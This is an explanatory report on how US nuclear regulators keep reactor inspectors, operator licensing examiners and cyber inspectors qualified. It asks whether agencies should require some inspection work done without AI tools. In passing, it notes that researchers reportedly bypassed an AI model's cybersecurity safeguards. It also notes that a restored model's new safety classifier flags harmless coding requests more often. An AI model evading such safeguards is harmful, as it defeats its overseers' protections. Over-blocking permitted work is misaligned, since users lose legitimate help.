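# Currency and unaided-proficiency requirements for regulatory inspectors and examiners

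## What qualification, currency and unaided proficiency mean

Regulatory inspectors and examiners check, on a government's behalf, whether licensed firms operate safely and within the law. An inspector from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) walks through a power plant, watches the crews and reads the maintenance records. A bank examiner reads loan files and questions managers about them. Agencies let inspectors and examiners work alone only after training, supervised practice and a test, and most then require further training at intervals. Agencies have begun to give their staff AI tools that search records, summarise them, flag oddities or draft text.

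Suppose the developer of such a tool withdraws it, the tool breaks down, or it keeps running but the agency has reason to distrust its output. Can the inspector still do the work, and what rule would ensure that? In aviation, pilots must have made a certain number of recent landings to carry passengers. An agency could likewise require each inspector to do a fixed number or percentage of inspections without AI tools. Judging such a rule requires knowing what it would protect, and "a qualified inspector" can mean at least four different things.

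### Four things that come apart

Qualification is an agency's formal finding that a person may inspect or examine independently. The NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, requires candidates to complete the programme within 24 months. For most types of inspector, it ends with a board of at least three people, who question the candidate for about two hours, mainly on applying technical knowledge in the field and much less on recall. A senior manager then certifies the result. The NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023) lists four areas of competence that the programme aims to develop: legal and regulatory processes, technical expertise, regulatory practices, and personal and interpersonal effectiveness. Bank supervisors call their equivalent a commission. In both fields, the finding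 is dated and based on what the assessors had seen by then.

Refresher training means the periodic courses a qualified person must take to stay qualified. The NRC wants these courses to review material from initial training, particularly for important tasks that are difficult and rarely come up. Afterwards, the agency can verify only that the inspector took the course and passed any exam.

Currency means having done a task recently and often enough to be allowed to keep doing it. Aviation rules call it recent experience. The NRC's *Maintaining Qualifications* (2025) requires each of its operator licensing examiners, who test the people who run reactor control rooms, to administer at least one complete operating test every calendar year. The term "currency" can mislead, because the manual also uses "current" for the classifications inspectors maintain, which for most classifications they do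 mainly by taking courses.

Proficiency is the ability to do a task to a stated standard, shown by a test or an observed performance. Of the four, only proficiency directly shows what the inspector could do tomorrow without the tool.

A lapse is the loss of the right to work independently because of a missed currency or training requirement. Requalification covers the steps that restore a qualification after a lapse or renew it at a fixed interval. For example, an NRC inspector who stopped taking refresher courses after a transfer may still join a team inspection under the team leader's supervision, but must make up the training before inspecting alone again.

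Proficiency, qualification and currency do not always coincide. Ruth Hallam, an invented inspector, could already run an inspection to her supervisor's satisfaction in the spring of 2022, but her qualification board did not meet until June, so for a few months she was proficient but unqualified. In 2024 she moved to a desk job at headquarters. For two years she inspected nothing, but she took every refresher course on time and kept her qualification. The NRC's requirements for a reactor operations inspector would allow this, because they consist of courses and simulator sessions and set no minimum number of inspections. She was qualified and up to date on training, but not current in any ordinary sense of the word.

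In 2026 she went back to the plants. She inspected every month, using an AI tool that picked which pumps and valves to look at and summarised the plant's own problem reports. A log of her inspections would show her as fully current. When the tool went down for a week, she read the reports herself and overlooked a recurring valve failure that she would have caught in 2022. If instead her unaided reading had been excellent but a long plant outage had made her miss a refresher deadline, she would have been proficient but behind on training.

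The NRC's rules provide for that last case. When an inspector has not completed the refresher requirements, NRC supervisors must evaluate whether the inspector is still proficient. A proficient inspector continues to work alone while the supervisor applies for a formal deviation, but one who needs more training must stop working alone. So the agency treats the courses as a means to proficiency. The appendix does not prescribe a test for that evaluation, and neither it nor the main chapter distinguishes work done with AI tools from work done without them. At the end of August, NRC (2026) still listed the June 2025 versions of both documents as current.

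### What "unaided" covers

An inspection is assisted when AI tools select, read, flag, rate or draft, and unaided when it is done without them. A defined part of an inspection can also be unaided, because an inspection involves several different tasks and a tool may do one but not the next. Dividing an inspection into five steps is enough for most purposes.

| Step | What the inspector does unaided | What an AI tool could take over |
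|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Decides which equipment, activities or files to examine | Ranking the candidates, or picking them |
| Reading records | Goes through logs, problem reports or loan files for signs of trouble | Searching, summarising, flagging anomalies |
| Observing on site | Walks past the equipment, watches staff, asks questions | Little directly; it may suggest what to ask or look at |
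| Judging significance | Decides whether a departure from the rules matters, and how much | Proposing a rating |
| Writing up | Sets out the finding and its evidence | Producing a draft |

The division fits the way the NRC organises its work, with separate manual chapters for screening issues, determining their significance and writing inspection reports. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July, treats preparing, selecting samples and pursuing findings as distinct activities. It describes on-site inspection as the most effective and preferred method.

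An inspector who uses ordinary software to sort a spreadsheet, query a database or search a file for a word is working unaided, as the term is used here. So is a reactor inspector who uses probabilistic risk models to choose samples, although this case is closer to the line because a model's ranking of components by risk partly determines the choice. Analysts built those models from stated assumptions that another analyst can trace. The NRC warns inspectors against relying on the rankings alone because, for example, they do not fully capture the importance of passive components and may give no direct insight into external events. Inspectors have to add their own thinking about risk. An agency that wanted a rule on unaided work would probably do better to list the tools the rule covers than to rely on the word "AI".

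Regulators have so far applied AI mostly to paperwork. The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan* proposes using it to identify patterns and potential issues and to automate document review and data analysis, which would free staff for oversight and inspection. The NRC is also working with the French and German authorities to study language processing that classifies and analyses the narrative parts of event reports. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that the agency's inventory listed only two AI uses as deployed, one of which was its internal chatbot, SimplifAI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a set of slides by NRC branch chief Tony Nakanishi, describes versions of SimplifAI tailored to project managers and technical reviewers. These licensing staff assess applications from plant owners, and their work resembles an inspector's only in the reading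 and writing.

Bank supervisors adopted such tools earlier. The trade outlet PostTrade 360 reported a pre-2025 European Central Bank (ECB) figure of 14 applications and platforms, built over three years, with more than 3,500 users at the ECB and the national supervisors. One of them, Athena, translates and analyses supervisory documents. A summary by the consultancy iason adds Delphi, for early detection of risks from market and social media data, and Medusa, for managing supervisory findings. These tools help with choosing targets, reading records and handling findings, though managing findings in a system is very different from deciding how serious they are.

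AI tools have changed on-site observation less than any other step of an inspection. An inspector could therefore stay good at observing a plant while getting worse at reading its records, and a count of whole inspections would not reveal the difference. Time records may not reveal it either, because the NRC does not count preparation and documentation as direct inspection effort. A log of direct hours would therefore omit much of the work for which inspectors are most likely to have used a tool.

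### Why an agency would want unaided skill

The plainest reason is that tools can become unavailable, sometimes without notice. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. The order required the company to cut off foreign nationals, both in the United States and abroad. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks.

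Few agencies would have moved their inspections onto a three-day-old model, so the episode probably had little or no effect on inspectors. But it shows that there can be little warning, and that the cause can be unrelated to inspection work. The trigger was a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which has no bearing on whether the model can summarise a maintenance log.

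*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reproduces Anthropic's notice that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that access to all its other models would continue. An agency that lost access to Fable 5 that evening could have switched to one of them, and a spare model surely costs less than keeping a whole inspectorate practised in unaided work. But the agency would need to check the spare model before relying on it for findings. The original model may also have changed when it returns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new safety classifier, a filter that blocks risky requests, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless ones more often in routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model.

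A backup from the same supplier would not have helped on 27 February, when the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, Associated Press). The directive gave agencies six months to remove the tools. FedScoop found that agencies faced changing or retiring uses ranging from coding assistance to workflow automation, and that some dropped the tools immediately and in some cases brought in another provider. Those that switched still had AI, so even a ban this broad is a reason to have a second supplier first and to prepare for unaided work second. Unaided skill is useful when the replacement is not yet in place or nobody has checked it.

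An agency also needs unaided proficiency to check its tools' output, even when the tools are working. The NRC states that its staff do not use AI as a substitute for professional judgment or legal interpretation. That assurance is meaningful only as long as staff can exercise that judgment without the tool. If a tool condenses 400 problem reports into two pages and omits the one that matters, someone who reads only the summary can't detect the omission. Somebody has to go back to the reports and be able to recognize a serious problem in them. The agency needs the same ability when it suspects that a tool has a systematic fault and must find out which past inspections were affected. Not every inspector needs this ability, however. A small audit team that regularly repeats a sample of assisted inspections by hand might be enough. Unaided proficiency would then be a specialism, and other inspectors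 would not have to practice it.

The remaining reason concerns firms that use the same models as their overseers. If a plant owner screens its problem reports with a model and the inspector reads what comes through with the same one, both could miss the same type of fault. At least one overseer has already shared a supplier with firms it oversees. Reuters' *US Treasury, federal housing agency ending use of Anthropic products* (2026) named the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the two mortgage companies it oversees, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, as giving up Anthropic's products in the same week. The report does not establish what any of them had used the products for, so it is evidence of a shared supplier but not of shared errors. It also suggests that a withdrawal can weaken a firm's internal checks and the regulator's external ones at the same time. An overseer could reduce the risk of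 common blind spots by choosing a different model from the firm's, but it would have to know which model the firm was using, and models from different developers may still share some blind spots.

These are all reasons to want unaided skill, but they do not show that working with AI tools erodes it. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken over part of it, needs separate evidence. Ruth Hallam missed the valve failure after months with the tool, but also after two years at a desk, so we cannot tell from her case which was responsible. Answering that question would require measuring inspectors' unaided work before and after the tool arrived, and comparing it with the work of similar inspectors who never had the tool. The nearest measurements come from endoscopy and accounting.

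If assisted work maintains unaided skill, compulsory unaided inspections would use scarce hours for very little benefit. If skill fades during any long break from the task, agencies should be as concerned about desk postings as about chatbot use. An inspector who learned the job with the tool switched on may never have acquired the unaided skill, so agencies should check for it in the qualification test, years before any currency rule would apply.

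## How US nuclear reactor inspectors keep their qualification

The NRC closely examines a reactor inspector's ability once, near the start of the inspector's career, and after that mostly counts hours of training. Chapter 1245 of its inspection manual and Appendix D1 to that chapter contain the rules for both stages. In March 2026 the agency decided to cut the hours its staff spend on routine inspections by more than a third. Inspectors may therefore get less practice and still meet the requirements for staying qualified.

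### Three journals and a board

A trainee works through three journals, each a list of courses, reading and on-the-job tasks that other staff sign off one by one. The basic journal introduces the agency, the inspector's role and the technology. Once a supervisor certifies that the trainee has finished it, the trainee may carry out limited parts of an inspection under detailed supervision. The general journal covers the knowledge and interpersonal skills that all inspectors need. The NRC has separate technical journals for operations, engineering, health physics, security, fire protection and other specialisms. Some courses end in a written examination, usually with a pass mark of 70%. The 24-month limit covers all three journals, though a branch chief can accept earlier training or work experience in place of some of the requirements.

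Chapter 1245 encourages supervisors to delegate signing off on trainees to people with proficient knowledge of the subject, which it defines as having applied that knowledge recently or applying it now. The NRC does not require such recent practice of inspectors in general.

The qualification board then checks whether the candidate can combine what they have learned. Its members pose scenarios, and the candidate explains what an inspector should do. The candidate's own supervisor cannot chair the board. The board may give a weak candidate a list of things to work on and a second hearing, or recommend against any further attempt if it thinks remedial work would not help. The hearing is a reasonable check on judgment, but the board members hear the candidate describe an inspection and do not watch one. Inspectors who pass do not face another board, even if they move to a different classification,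 though they then have two years to meet the new training requirements.

Since June 2025 the chapter has included another route, for resident inspectors, who are stationed at a plant and observe it daily. The NRC first ran this route as a pilot, and it relies much more on watching people work. The NRC analysed the resident's job, divided it into critical tasks and wrote performance standards for them. A mentor watches the trainee do the work and records either an acceptable performance or the skills that need more practice.

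The training has three phases. In the fundamental phase, trainees prepare for work at a reactor site, and in the basic phase they perform a resident inspector's basic duties under direct supervision. Before they can move on, their branch chief or a delegate observes them at the plant to check whether they can determine the state of the plant, spot issues that need follow-up, prepare and carry out inspection samples, and deal with the plant's staff. In the third phase, they work as apprentices, doing the day-to-day work independently while the senior resident teaches them the more complex parts.

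The last step is a practical assessment in which the trainee performs selected parts of the critical tasks, under pressure and in a simulated environment, before a panel of at least three people who are or have been qualified resident inspectors. This is the closest thing in the chapter to a test of unaided proficiency for inspectors. The NRC would only have to specify that candidates work without AI tools to make it one. But residents take the assessment only once. After that, they have the same refresher requirements as operations inspectors who qualified before a board.

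### What the three-year cycle counts

Appendix D1 sets out those requirements. Newly qualified operations and engineering inspectors must take two further courses by the end of the third calendar year, one on evaluating root-cause reports and one on probabilistic risk assessment. Like inspectors in most other classifications, they also take refresher training in three-year cycles. The NRC sets minimum refresher hours for several classifications.

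| Classification | Minimum hours per three-year cycle | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Operations inspector; resident inspector who took the practical route | 72 | Technology courses, with 36 of the hours including a simulator refresher |
| Engineering inspector | 36 | A technology review course or an approved alternative |
| Health physics inspector | 36 | Approved courses, webinars, conferences or workshops |
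| Research and test reactor inspector | 36 | Approved courses; with permission, exchanges with colleagues or a joint inspection |

Over the cycle, 72 hours averages three working days a year, and 36 hours averages a day and a half. The simulator refresher at least requires inspectors to do something, and it should help them remember how a plant behaves and what its operators are supposed to do in an emergency. But it seems unlikely to maintain their ability to find a recurring fault in a year of maintenance records. The technology courses are flexible. An engineering inspector about to inspect motor-operated valves, for example, can ask to take a course on those valves instead of the standard review. Inspectors also take annual training on the NRC's oversight process, which may be a seminar or just a document to read and sign.

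The only entry in the table that mentions inspecting is the optional joint inspection for research reactors. Elsewhere in Appendix D1, the NRC requires operator licensing examiners to give an operating test every year and cybersecurity inspectors to spend at least a week per cycle on cyber inspections. It has no equivalent practice requirement for operations and engineering inspectors. This may be because nobody expected working inspectors to have too few inspections to do.

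The deadlines are looser than "every three years" suggests, because the training falls due at the end of a calendar year. Ruth Hallam, the invented inspector who qualified in June 2022, would have had until December 2025 to finish her first refresher cycle. A regional division director could have given her up to another year without asking headquarters, but only the responsible programme office could have granted more. To get such a deviation, her supervisor would have had to explain the delay, give grounds for believing she was still proficient, and propose any measures needed to make up for the missed training. With the extra year, she could have completed the courses as late as four and a half years after qualifying.

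An inspector whose qualification lapses must make up the refresher training before inspecting alone again, and do anything else that her supervisor or division director thinks necessary. A careful supervisor would probably ask for several supervised inspections, but the rules do not require them, and the inspector does not have to go before a qualification board again. The requirements are not much greater after a long absence than after a short one. Appendix D1 says the NRC may accept, for example, an inspector retaking the original boiling-water reactor courses after ten years away from that technology, but it does not require this.

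The NRC introduced annual refresher training after a task force studied the damage to the reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, discovered in 2002. It added compulsory material on plant modifications and design requirements in response to lessons-learned reports on the Fort Calhoun and San Onofre plants. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, reports that the agency's regions once differed widely in the number of low-significance findings they recorded, with the widest gap in 2013. Guidance and training in 2015 helped narrow the gap, although King warns that the effect diminishes as inspectors leave. This is some evidence that training can help inspectors apply a threshold more consistently, but it doesn't establish whether training helps them notice faults in the first place.

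### What supervisors can see

The NRC acknowledges that more than three years may pass between refresher courses. It relies on supervisors to notice when an inspector needs help sooner, partly by observing inspectors in the field, as Chapter 0102 of the manual requires. For operations and engineering inspectors, then, the check on actual performance is a supervisor's judgment.

The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* (Chapter 0102) traces the policy to industry feedback and internal reviews. Its stated aims are effective direction of the work, communication and objectivity. The NRC's *Change Notice 25-004* (2025), which accompanied the latest revision, links the chapter to a 1991 Commission instruction to gather feedback from plant owners and report on it every year. These origins suggest that the chapter is at least as much about how inspectors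 conduct themselves as about how many faults they find.

A supervisor who accompanies an inspector around a plant can judge whether the inspector asks sensible questions and treats the plant's staff fairly. Judging what the inspector has missed is harder, because the supervisor would have to examine the same equipment independently. A field visit also shows little about how well the inspector reads records, which may happen in an office beforehand, with or without an AI tool. Field observation therefore works best for on-site work, the part of inspection that AI tools have changed least. To check how well an inspector reads records, a supervisor could take a batch of problem reports the inspector had already screened and review them again by hand.

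The NRC's checks on its training programme have a similar gap. The agency reviews qualification board results, feedback forms and comments from regional representatives. Board results cover people who have just finished training, so they cannot show whether an inspector who qualified ten years ago still finds what a new inspector would.

### The 38% cut

On 25 March 2026 the Commission, the appointees who head the NRC, approved a large reduction in baseline inspections, which the agency carries out at every plant. King's paper had proposed the following annual hours of direct inspection, estimated for a site with two pressurized-water reactors.

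| Area | Current hours | Proposed hours | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | −30% |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | −56% |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | −38% |
| Security | 287 | 149 | −48% |
| Problem identification, event follow-up and performance indicators | 327 | 165 | −50% |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | −38% |

The total includes security cuts from a companion paper and steps the agency had taken before the vote. In July 2025, for instance, it told inspectors to complete the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of the customary average.

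According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission also changed the staff's plan. The staff had wanted to abolish a team inspection that examines how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems. The Commission kept it but cut the team by two members, narrowed its scope and scheduled it every three years instead of every two. It also changed a new 175-hour engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, which cuts roughly another 117 hours a year from the staff's total. Keeping the team inspection adds some hours back. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), published after the vote, still gives the reduction as 38%, which the staff had calculated for their own version, so the actual reduction may be somewhat larger.

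The NRC's main reason is that plants perform better than they did when the present system began in 2000. According to King, the annual number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60%. Since 2020, unplanned reactor shutdowns have occurred at about half the rate of the system's first five years. Inspection findings above the lowest level of significance have averaged about 70% fewer per year since 2015 than before. The staff also looked for procedures that used many hours and produced few findings. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 had directed the agency to make inspections more efficient, and a presidential order of May 2025 had directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants.

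These trends are good evidence that the plants have improved, but weaker evidence that they will stay that way with less inspection. King concedes that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours are needed. His paper compares 2,165 hours in 2000 with 2,012 just before the changes, a 7% drop, and concludes that performance has improved faster than inspection has shrunk. Bradley Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, called this account somewhat misleading because hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 before falling. Plants were also improving during the years of heavier inspection, and the figures can't show how much of the improvement was due to inspectors.

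In *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026), Matthew Marzano objected to judging engineering inspections by how serious their findings are. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find has not yet caused harm. Marzano and Crowell wanted these inspections every year. The chairman, Ho Nieh, wanted them every three years and prevailed, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. Nieh argued that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures when they needed to.

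NRC staff acknowledged that without large teams, inspectors may miss some hidden faults and learn less from one another, and the agency may take longer to notice early signs of decline. Before the vote, CNN's Ella Nilsen wrote in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* that the cuts allowed for more self-policing by the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticised a related decision to phase out NRC-led mock attacks that test plants' security forces.

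The Commission also raised the threshold for recording a finding. For many types of problem, an inspector will now need to show an actual effect on the plant, and King expects fewer findings of very low significance in public reports. The Region III office declined to concur with the proposal, which went to the Commission with a non-concurrence on this threshold in a non-public enclosure. Written findings are one of the few records of an inspector's work, so with fewer of them a supervisor has less evidence for judging whether an inspector still finds important problems.

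### Less practice, more courses

Fewer inspection hours would not mean less practice for each inspector if the NRC lost inspectors as fast as it cut hours. Crowell told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work* (2026). But those figures cover the whole agency and do not show how many of the people who left were inspectors.

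Resident inspectors will probably keep most of their practice, though of a different kind. Under the staff's plan, they would spend a net 232 fewer hours a year per site on their usual procedures. They would instead spend 40 to 80 hours on the new engineering inspection and about 60 on emergency preparedness, security and other areas that regional specialists used to cover, with the remaining time held in reserve for extra inspections. The engineering share will presumably be smaller now that the inspection takes place only every three years. Marzano worried about overburdening resident inspectors and asked for an analysis of what they would need to learn.

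King gives preserving inspector proficiency as one reason for moving this work to the resident inspectors. The NRC's senior staff evidently think that inspectors stay proficient partly by doing inspections. The agency used that idea to plan its workload, but the rule on how operations and engineering inspectors keep their qualification does not include it.

Regional engineering inspectors stand to lose far more inspection time. The old programme averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The new figure of 175 hours every three years is about 58 a year, nearly 80% less. If ten engineering inspectors covered twenty sites, each one's average time on these inspections would fall from 560 hours a year to about 117. The remaining work would let only about two of the ten keep their old amount of practice. The other eight could do different inspections, or none, and all ten would remain qualified as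 long as they kept up their 36 hours of technology training and the other required courses. A rule requiring a minimum share of unaided inspections would also produce much less unaided practice, because the share would come from a smaller total.

The Commission told the staff to broaden regional inspectors' skills so that they could use their spare time for licensing work as the agency shifts its attention from oversight to licensing. Crowell objected that inspectors and licensing reviewers are "not necessarily fungible" and that short, focused training cannot easily prepare people for either role. He asked that qualified inspectors who want to continue doing some inspections have the opportunity. This was the closest thing to a currency provision in the debate over the cut, though it would have been voluntary. The Commission did not include it in its instructions to the staff.

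They do include training. The staff must set up a structured refresher programme for all regional inspectors and develop initial and refresher courses for residents who need them for their new areas. The staff should also consider a formal process for periodically assessing whether inspector training works and where it leaves gaps in knowledge or performance. This could be the most useful of the three instructions if the assessment measured what inspectors detect, because the NRC would then learn whether courses make up for lost practice. As of 13 July, NRC (2026) listed new versions of the chapters on baseline inspections and on screening findings, but the agency had not revised the training rules.

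King's paper also reports that NRC staff used AI tools when they reviewed the full set of inspection procedures for overlaps and redundancies. AI has therefore already helped decide what inspectors will look at, which is different from helping them carry out inspections. FedScoop found two deployed AI uses in the agency's inventory and described neither as an inspection tool. Together, these findings suggest that AI-assisted inspection was still uncommon at the NRC, or at least that the agency had documented little of it.

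The reforms could make it more common. One of the new radiation-protection inspections consists almost entirely of reviewing documents and checking data, so the staff designed it to be done fully remotely. AI tools can take over this kind of work most easily. Some regional inspectors will also move part-time into licensing, where the NRC has already tailored versions of its chatbot for the staff. These inspectors may come to do most of their technical reading with an AI tool, and then return to a plant a few times a year with their refresher hours complete. The Commission did not say whether the new courses should include any practice in reading plant records without AI tools.

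## Nuclear examiners and cyber inspectors who must practise to stay qualified

The NRC requires three groups of staff to do a minimum amount of the actual work within a fixed period to stay qualified: examiners who test power-reactor operators, examiners who test research-reactor operators, and cybersecurity inspectors. It sets these currency rules in Appendix D1, which lets reactor operations inspectors stay qualified by taking courses instead.

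### What an examiner does

Each person at the controls of a US power reactor needs an NRC licence as a reactor operator or senior reactor operator. Applicants take a written examination and an operating test, and NRC examiners recommend whether to grant the licence. Plant owners may write the tests, subject to the examiners' review. The NRC's *Operator Licensing (OL) Examiner Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2026), which is Appendix C10 of the manual's qualification chapter, sets out how examiners learn the job.

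An operating test has two parts. In the walk-through, the applicant carries out set tasks one at a time. Each task has specified starting conditions, a cue to begin, a standard to meet and critical steps. In the simulator part, applicants run a simulated control room through a scenario that can include routine operations, instrument and component failures, and a major plant upset. The examiner watches, asks follow-up questions and rates each applicant on a set of competencies. Afterwards, the examiner grades any deficiencies, writes up the evidence and makes a recommendation.

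Appendix C10 sets three levels of qualification. Limited examiners can only help administer and grade operating tests. Full examiners can also prepare these tests, and can prepare, administer and grade written examinations. Chief examiners lead the team.

Most inspectors face a qualification board, but a candidate examiner instead watches at least two examinations at plants, then administers and grades a complete operating test in front of a chief examiner. The NRC estimates this exercise takes 50 to 100 hours, including preparation and grading. The chief examiner steps in if the candidate's handling of the test would otherwise prevent the NRC from making a valid licensing decision. The chief examiner also comments on how the candidate ran the test, but must not discuss anything that might bias the candidate's assessment of the applicant.

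If the applicant makes no mistakes worth grading, the chief examiner gives the examiner candidate information about another applicant to evaluate. This ensures that every new examiner has graded a poor performance at least once. The exercise works a little like a seeded finding, a known defect placed in test material to see whether an inspector detects it.

### One complete test a year

The NRC requires a complete operating test of each examiner every calendar year, in addition to training. Examiners take the same technology and simulator refreshers as operations inspectors, take a refresher in examination techniques every three years, and cover the material from each national examiners' conference.

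An examiner who misses a year must be assessed by a certified chief examiner, preferably the head of the regional licensing branch. The process resembles the original qualifying test. The examiner administers a complete operating test and drafts the report on the applicant. The chief examiner then reviews the report and signs it as "Examiner of Record", taking formal responsibility for the result. The completed assessment counts as the examiner's test for the year. After more than 24 months of inactivity, the examiner must also take refresher training in examination techniques to reactivate the certification.

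Martin Doyle, an invented examiner, misses one year and then another.

| Date | What happens | Where it leaves him |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | He administers a complete operating test | He has met the requirement for 2024 |
| 2025 | The plant postpones his only examination | At the end of December he has missed a year |
| May 2026 | He is due to give a test under a chief examiner's assessment, which would restore him and cover 2026, but he falls ill | He still needs the assessment |
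| October 2026 | Two years have passed since his last test | He now needs refresher training as well |
| December 2026 | The year ends without a test | He has missed a second year |
| March 2027 | He takes the refresher training, then gives a complete test under assessment | If he does well, he is restored and has met the requirement for 2027 |

The table counts inactivity from Doyle's last test, although the NRC does not define inactivity in Appendix D1. It also does not specify whether the training or the assessment comes first, but taking the training first makes more sense.

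After either missed year, requalifying means performing the whole task under observation. An operations inspector may be able to restore a lapsed qualification with courses alone, but Doyle has to show a chief examiner that he can still conduct an examination.

Because the rule counts calendar years, an examiner who gives one test in early January 2025 and the next in late December 2026 can go almost two years between tests without missing a year. Another who gives a test in December 2024 and the next in January 2026 has been away for only 13 months but needs an assessment. An earlier edition of Appendix C10, the NRC's *Operator Licensing (OL) Examiner Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2003), would have treated these cases the other way round, since examiners were to give a test every 12 months, with 15 months as the limit. That was a better measure of how recently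 someone had practised. The NRC may have changed it because calendar years are simpler to administer, but the revision histories give no reason.

Running one test a year also keeps an examiner current in everything they are qualified to do. The NRC does not require a test on each reactor design, though many examiners may be qualified on several. A full examiner can go years without drafting a written examination and still be current. A test counts even if the applicant performs perfectly and the examiner has no errors to catch. The NRC guards against this when it first qualifies examiners, but not when it counts their yearly tests.

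Staff of the headquarters programme office and certified regional branch chiefs are generally exempt, though a headquarters branch chief decides case by case whether any of them needs testing. The NRC justifies the exemption by their daily involvement in the programme, which includes auditing other examiners' tests and teaching the course on operating tests. In effect, it accepts reviewing and teaching as substitutes for doing the task. An agency could make the same argument for inspectors who spend their time checking AI-drafted findings, but it would be weaker, because someone auditing an operating test sees everything the applicant does, whereas an inspector checking a tool's summary may never open the records behind it.

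### Examiners for research reactors

Operators of research and test reactors also need licences, and a separate group of NRC examiners tests them. The yearly minimum for these examiners is broader, because each must develop, administer and grade at least one complete written examination and one operating test every calendar year. They therefore have to practise writing examinations as well as giving them, and writing is the part of the job that an AI tool could most easily take over.

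A certified chief examiner or the branch chief must assess any examiner who does not administer the two examinations in a given year. The assessment is similar to the qualifying test in the NRC's *Research and Test Reactor Operator Licensing Examiner* (2021), in which an auditor assesses the candidate's work from preparing for the examination through to the tasks after it. There is no additional step after 24 months.

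The requirement and the penalty do not quite match. An examiner who administers and grades an examination that a colleague wrote has not met the requirement to develop one, but she has administered one, so it is unclear whether she needs the assessment. The same ambiguity would arise if a chatbot wrote most of the questions and she only approved them.

### One week of cyber inspection in three years

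Cybersecurity inspectors check whether a plant has identified the digital equipment that matters for safety, security and emergency response, and whether it protects that equipment from attack. The NRC's *Cybersecurity Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal* (2022) is open to newcomers and to inspectors already qualified in another field, such as engineering or physical security. To stay qualified, inspectors must attend an annual meeting of cyber inspectors, or do approved training instead, and take part in at least one week of cyber inspection in every three-year cycle.

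One week is about one inspection, since the NRC's *Cybersecurity* procedure, which took effect in January 2026, calls for a team to spend a week at each plant every three years. The team normally consists of two regional inspectors and a subject-matter expert, and it selects three critical systems to inspect. The NRC budgets about 70 hours of direct inspection, or about 45 at plants that run an acceptable programme for testing their own defences. If the two regional inspectors split all the work equally, each would do about 35 hours at the first kind of plant and 22 or 23 at the second, but the currency rule does not distinguish between the two kinds of plant.

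Most working cyber inspectors probably exceed the minimum easily. A region with 18 plants would carry out 18 of these inspections in a three-year cycle, each with places for two regional inspectors. If the region had six cyber inspectors, each would average six inspections per cycle. The minimum would affect only people who rarely do this work, such as an engineering inspector who added cyber as a second qualification.

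The rule for cyber inspectors is the easiest of the three to avoid. A branch chief can approve alternative training for an inspector who can't meet the requirements because of circumstances beyond her control. As written, this exception covers even the week of inspection, so a course could replace the practice. The NRC sets no special assessment for cyber inspectors who fall short, so they get only the supervisor's evaluation that follows any missed refresher training.

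Elsewhere in Appendix D1, the NRC treats practice as one acceptable form of training, whereas the examiners' yearly test is required whatever courses they take. Safety culture assessors, who study the attitudes of a plant's staff to safety, can either take refresher training on focus groups or join an inspection once per cycle. A senior reactor analyst whose qualification has lapsed may be able to meet part of the requirements by evaluating a risk under a qualified analyst's instruction.

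### Why these groups and not operations inspectors

The NRC has said what the examiners' rule is for, but not why such rules apply only to these groups, so any fuller explanation is an inference. In 2003, it wrote that examiners should give a test each year "in order to maintain proficiency", a reason that would apply equally to requiring inspectors to carry out inspections. It moved the refresher rules to Appendix D1 in 2009 without discussing the yearly test. The revision history for August 2022 lists new requalification requirements for research-reactor examiners, also without a reason. The February 2026 revision of Appendix C10 drew on an analysis of the examiner's job, but the NRC used that analysis to separate limited from full examiners.

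The most likely reason for the requirement is that examiners and cyber inspectors do this work irregularly. The 2003 edition provided for part-time examiners who would only help with operating tests, and the current one refers to qualified chief examiners who work outside the licensing branches. Such people could easily go a year without giving a test. Each plant has a cyber inspection only once every three years. Operations inspectors, by contrast, inspect as their main job. The NRC exempts programme-office staff because they deal with examinations every day, which fits this explanation.

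A second possible reason is that examiners make important decisions about individuals, who can challenge them at a hearing. In 2014 the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, which hears such cases for the NRC, overturned the staff's refusal of a senior operator's licence at the Vogtle plant, and trainee examiners now study the ruling. An agency that may have to defend a failing grade has good reason to want its examiners in practice. But the yearly test was already in the 2003 edition, so the Vogtle case can't have prompted it, and this explanation doesn't cover cyber inspectors.

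Operating tests are also easy to count, because each has a clear beginning and end, and easy to check, because a chief examiner can watch the same applicant and compare grades. This helps explain why the NRC can ask for an observed performance after a missed year. But the NRC never set a minimum for engineering inspectors, even though team inspections are also easy to count.

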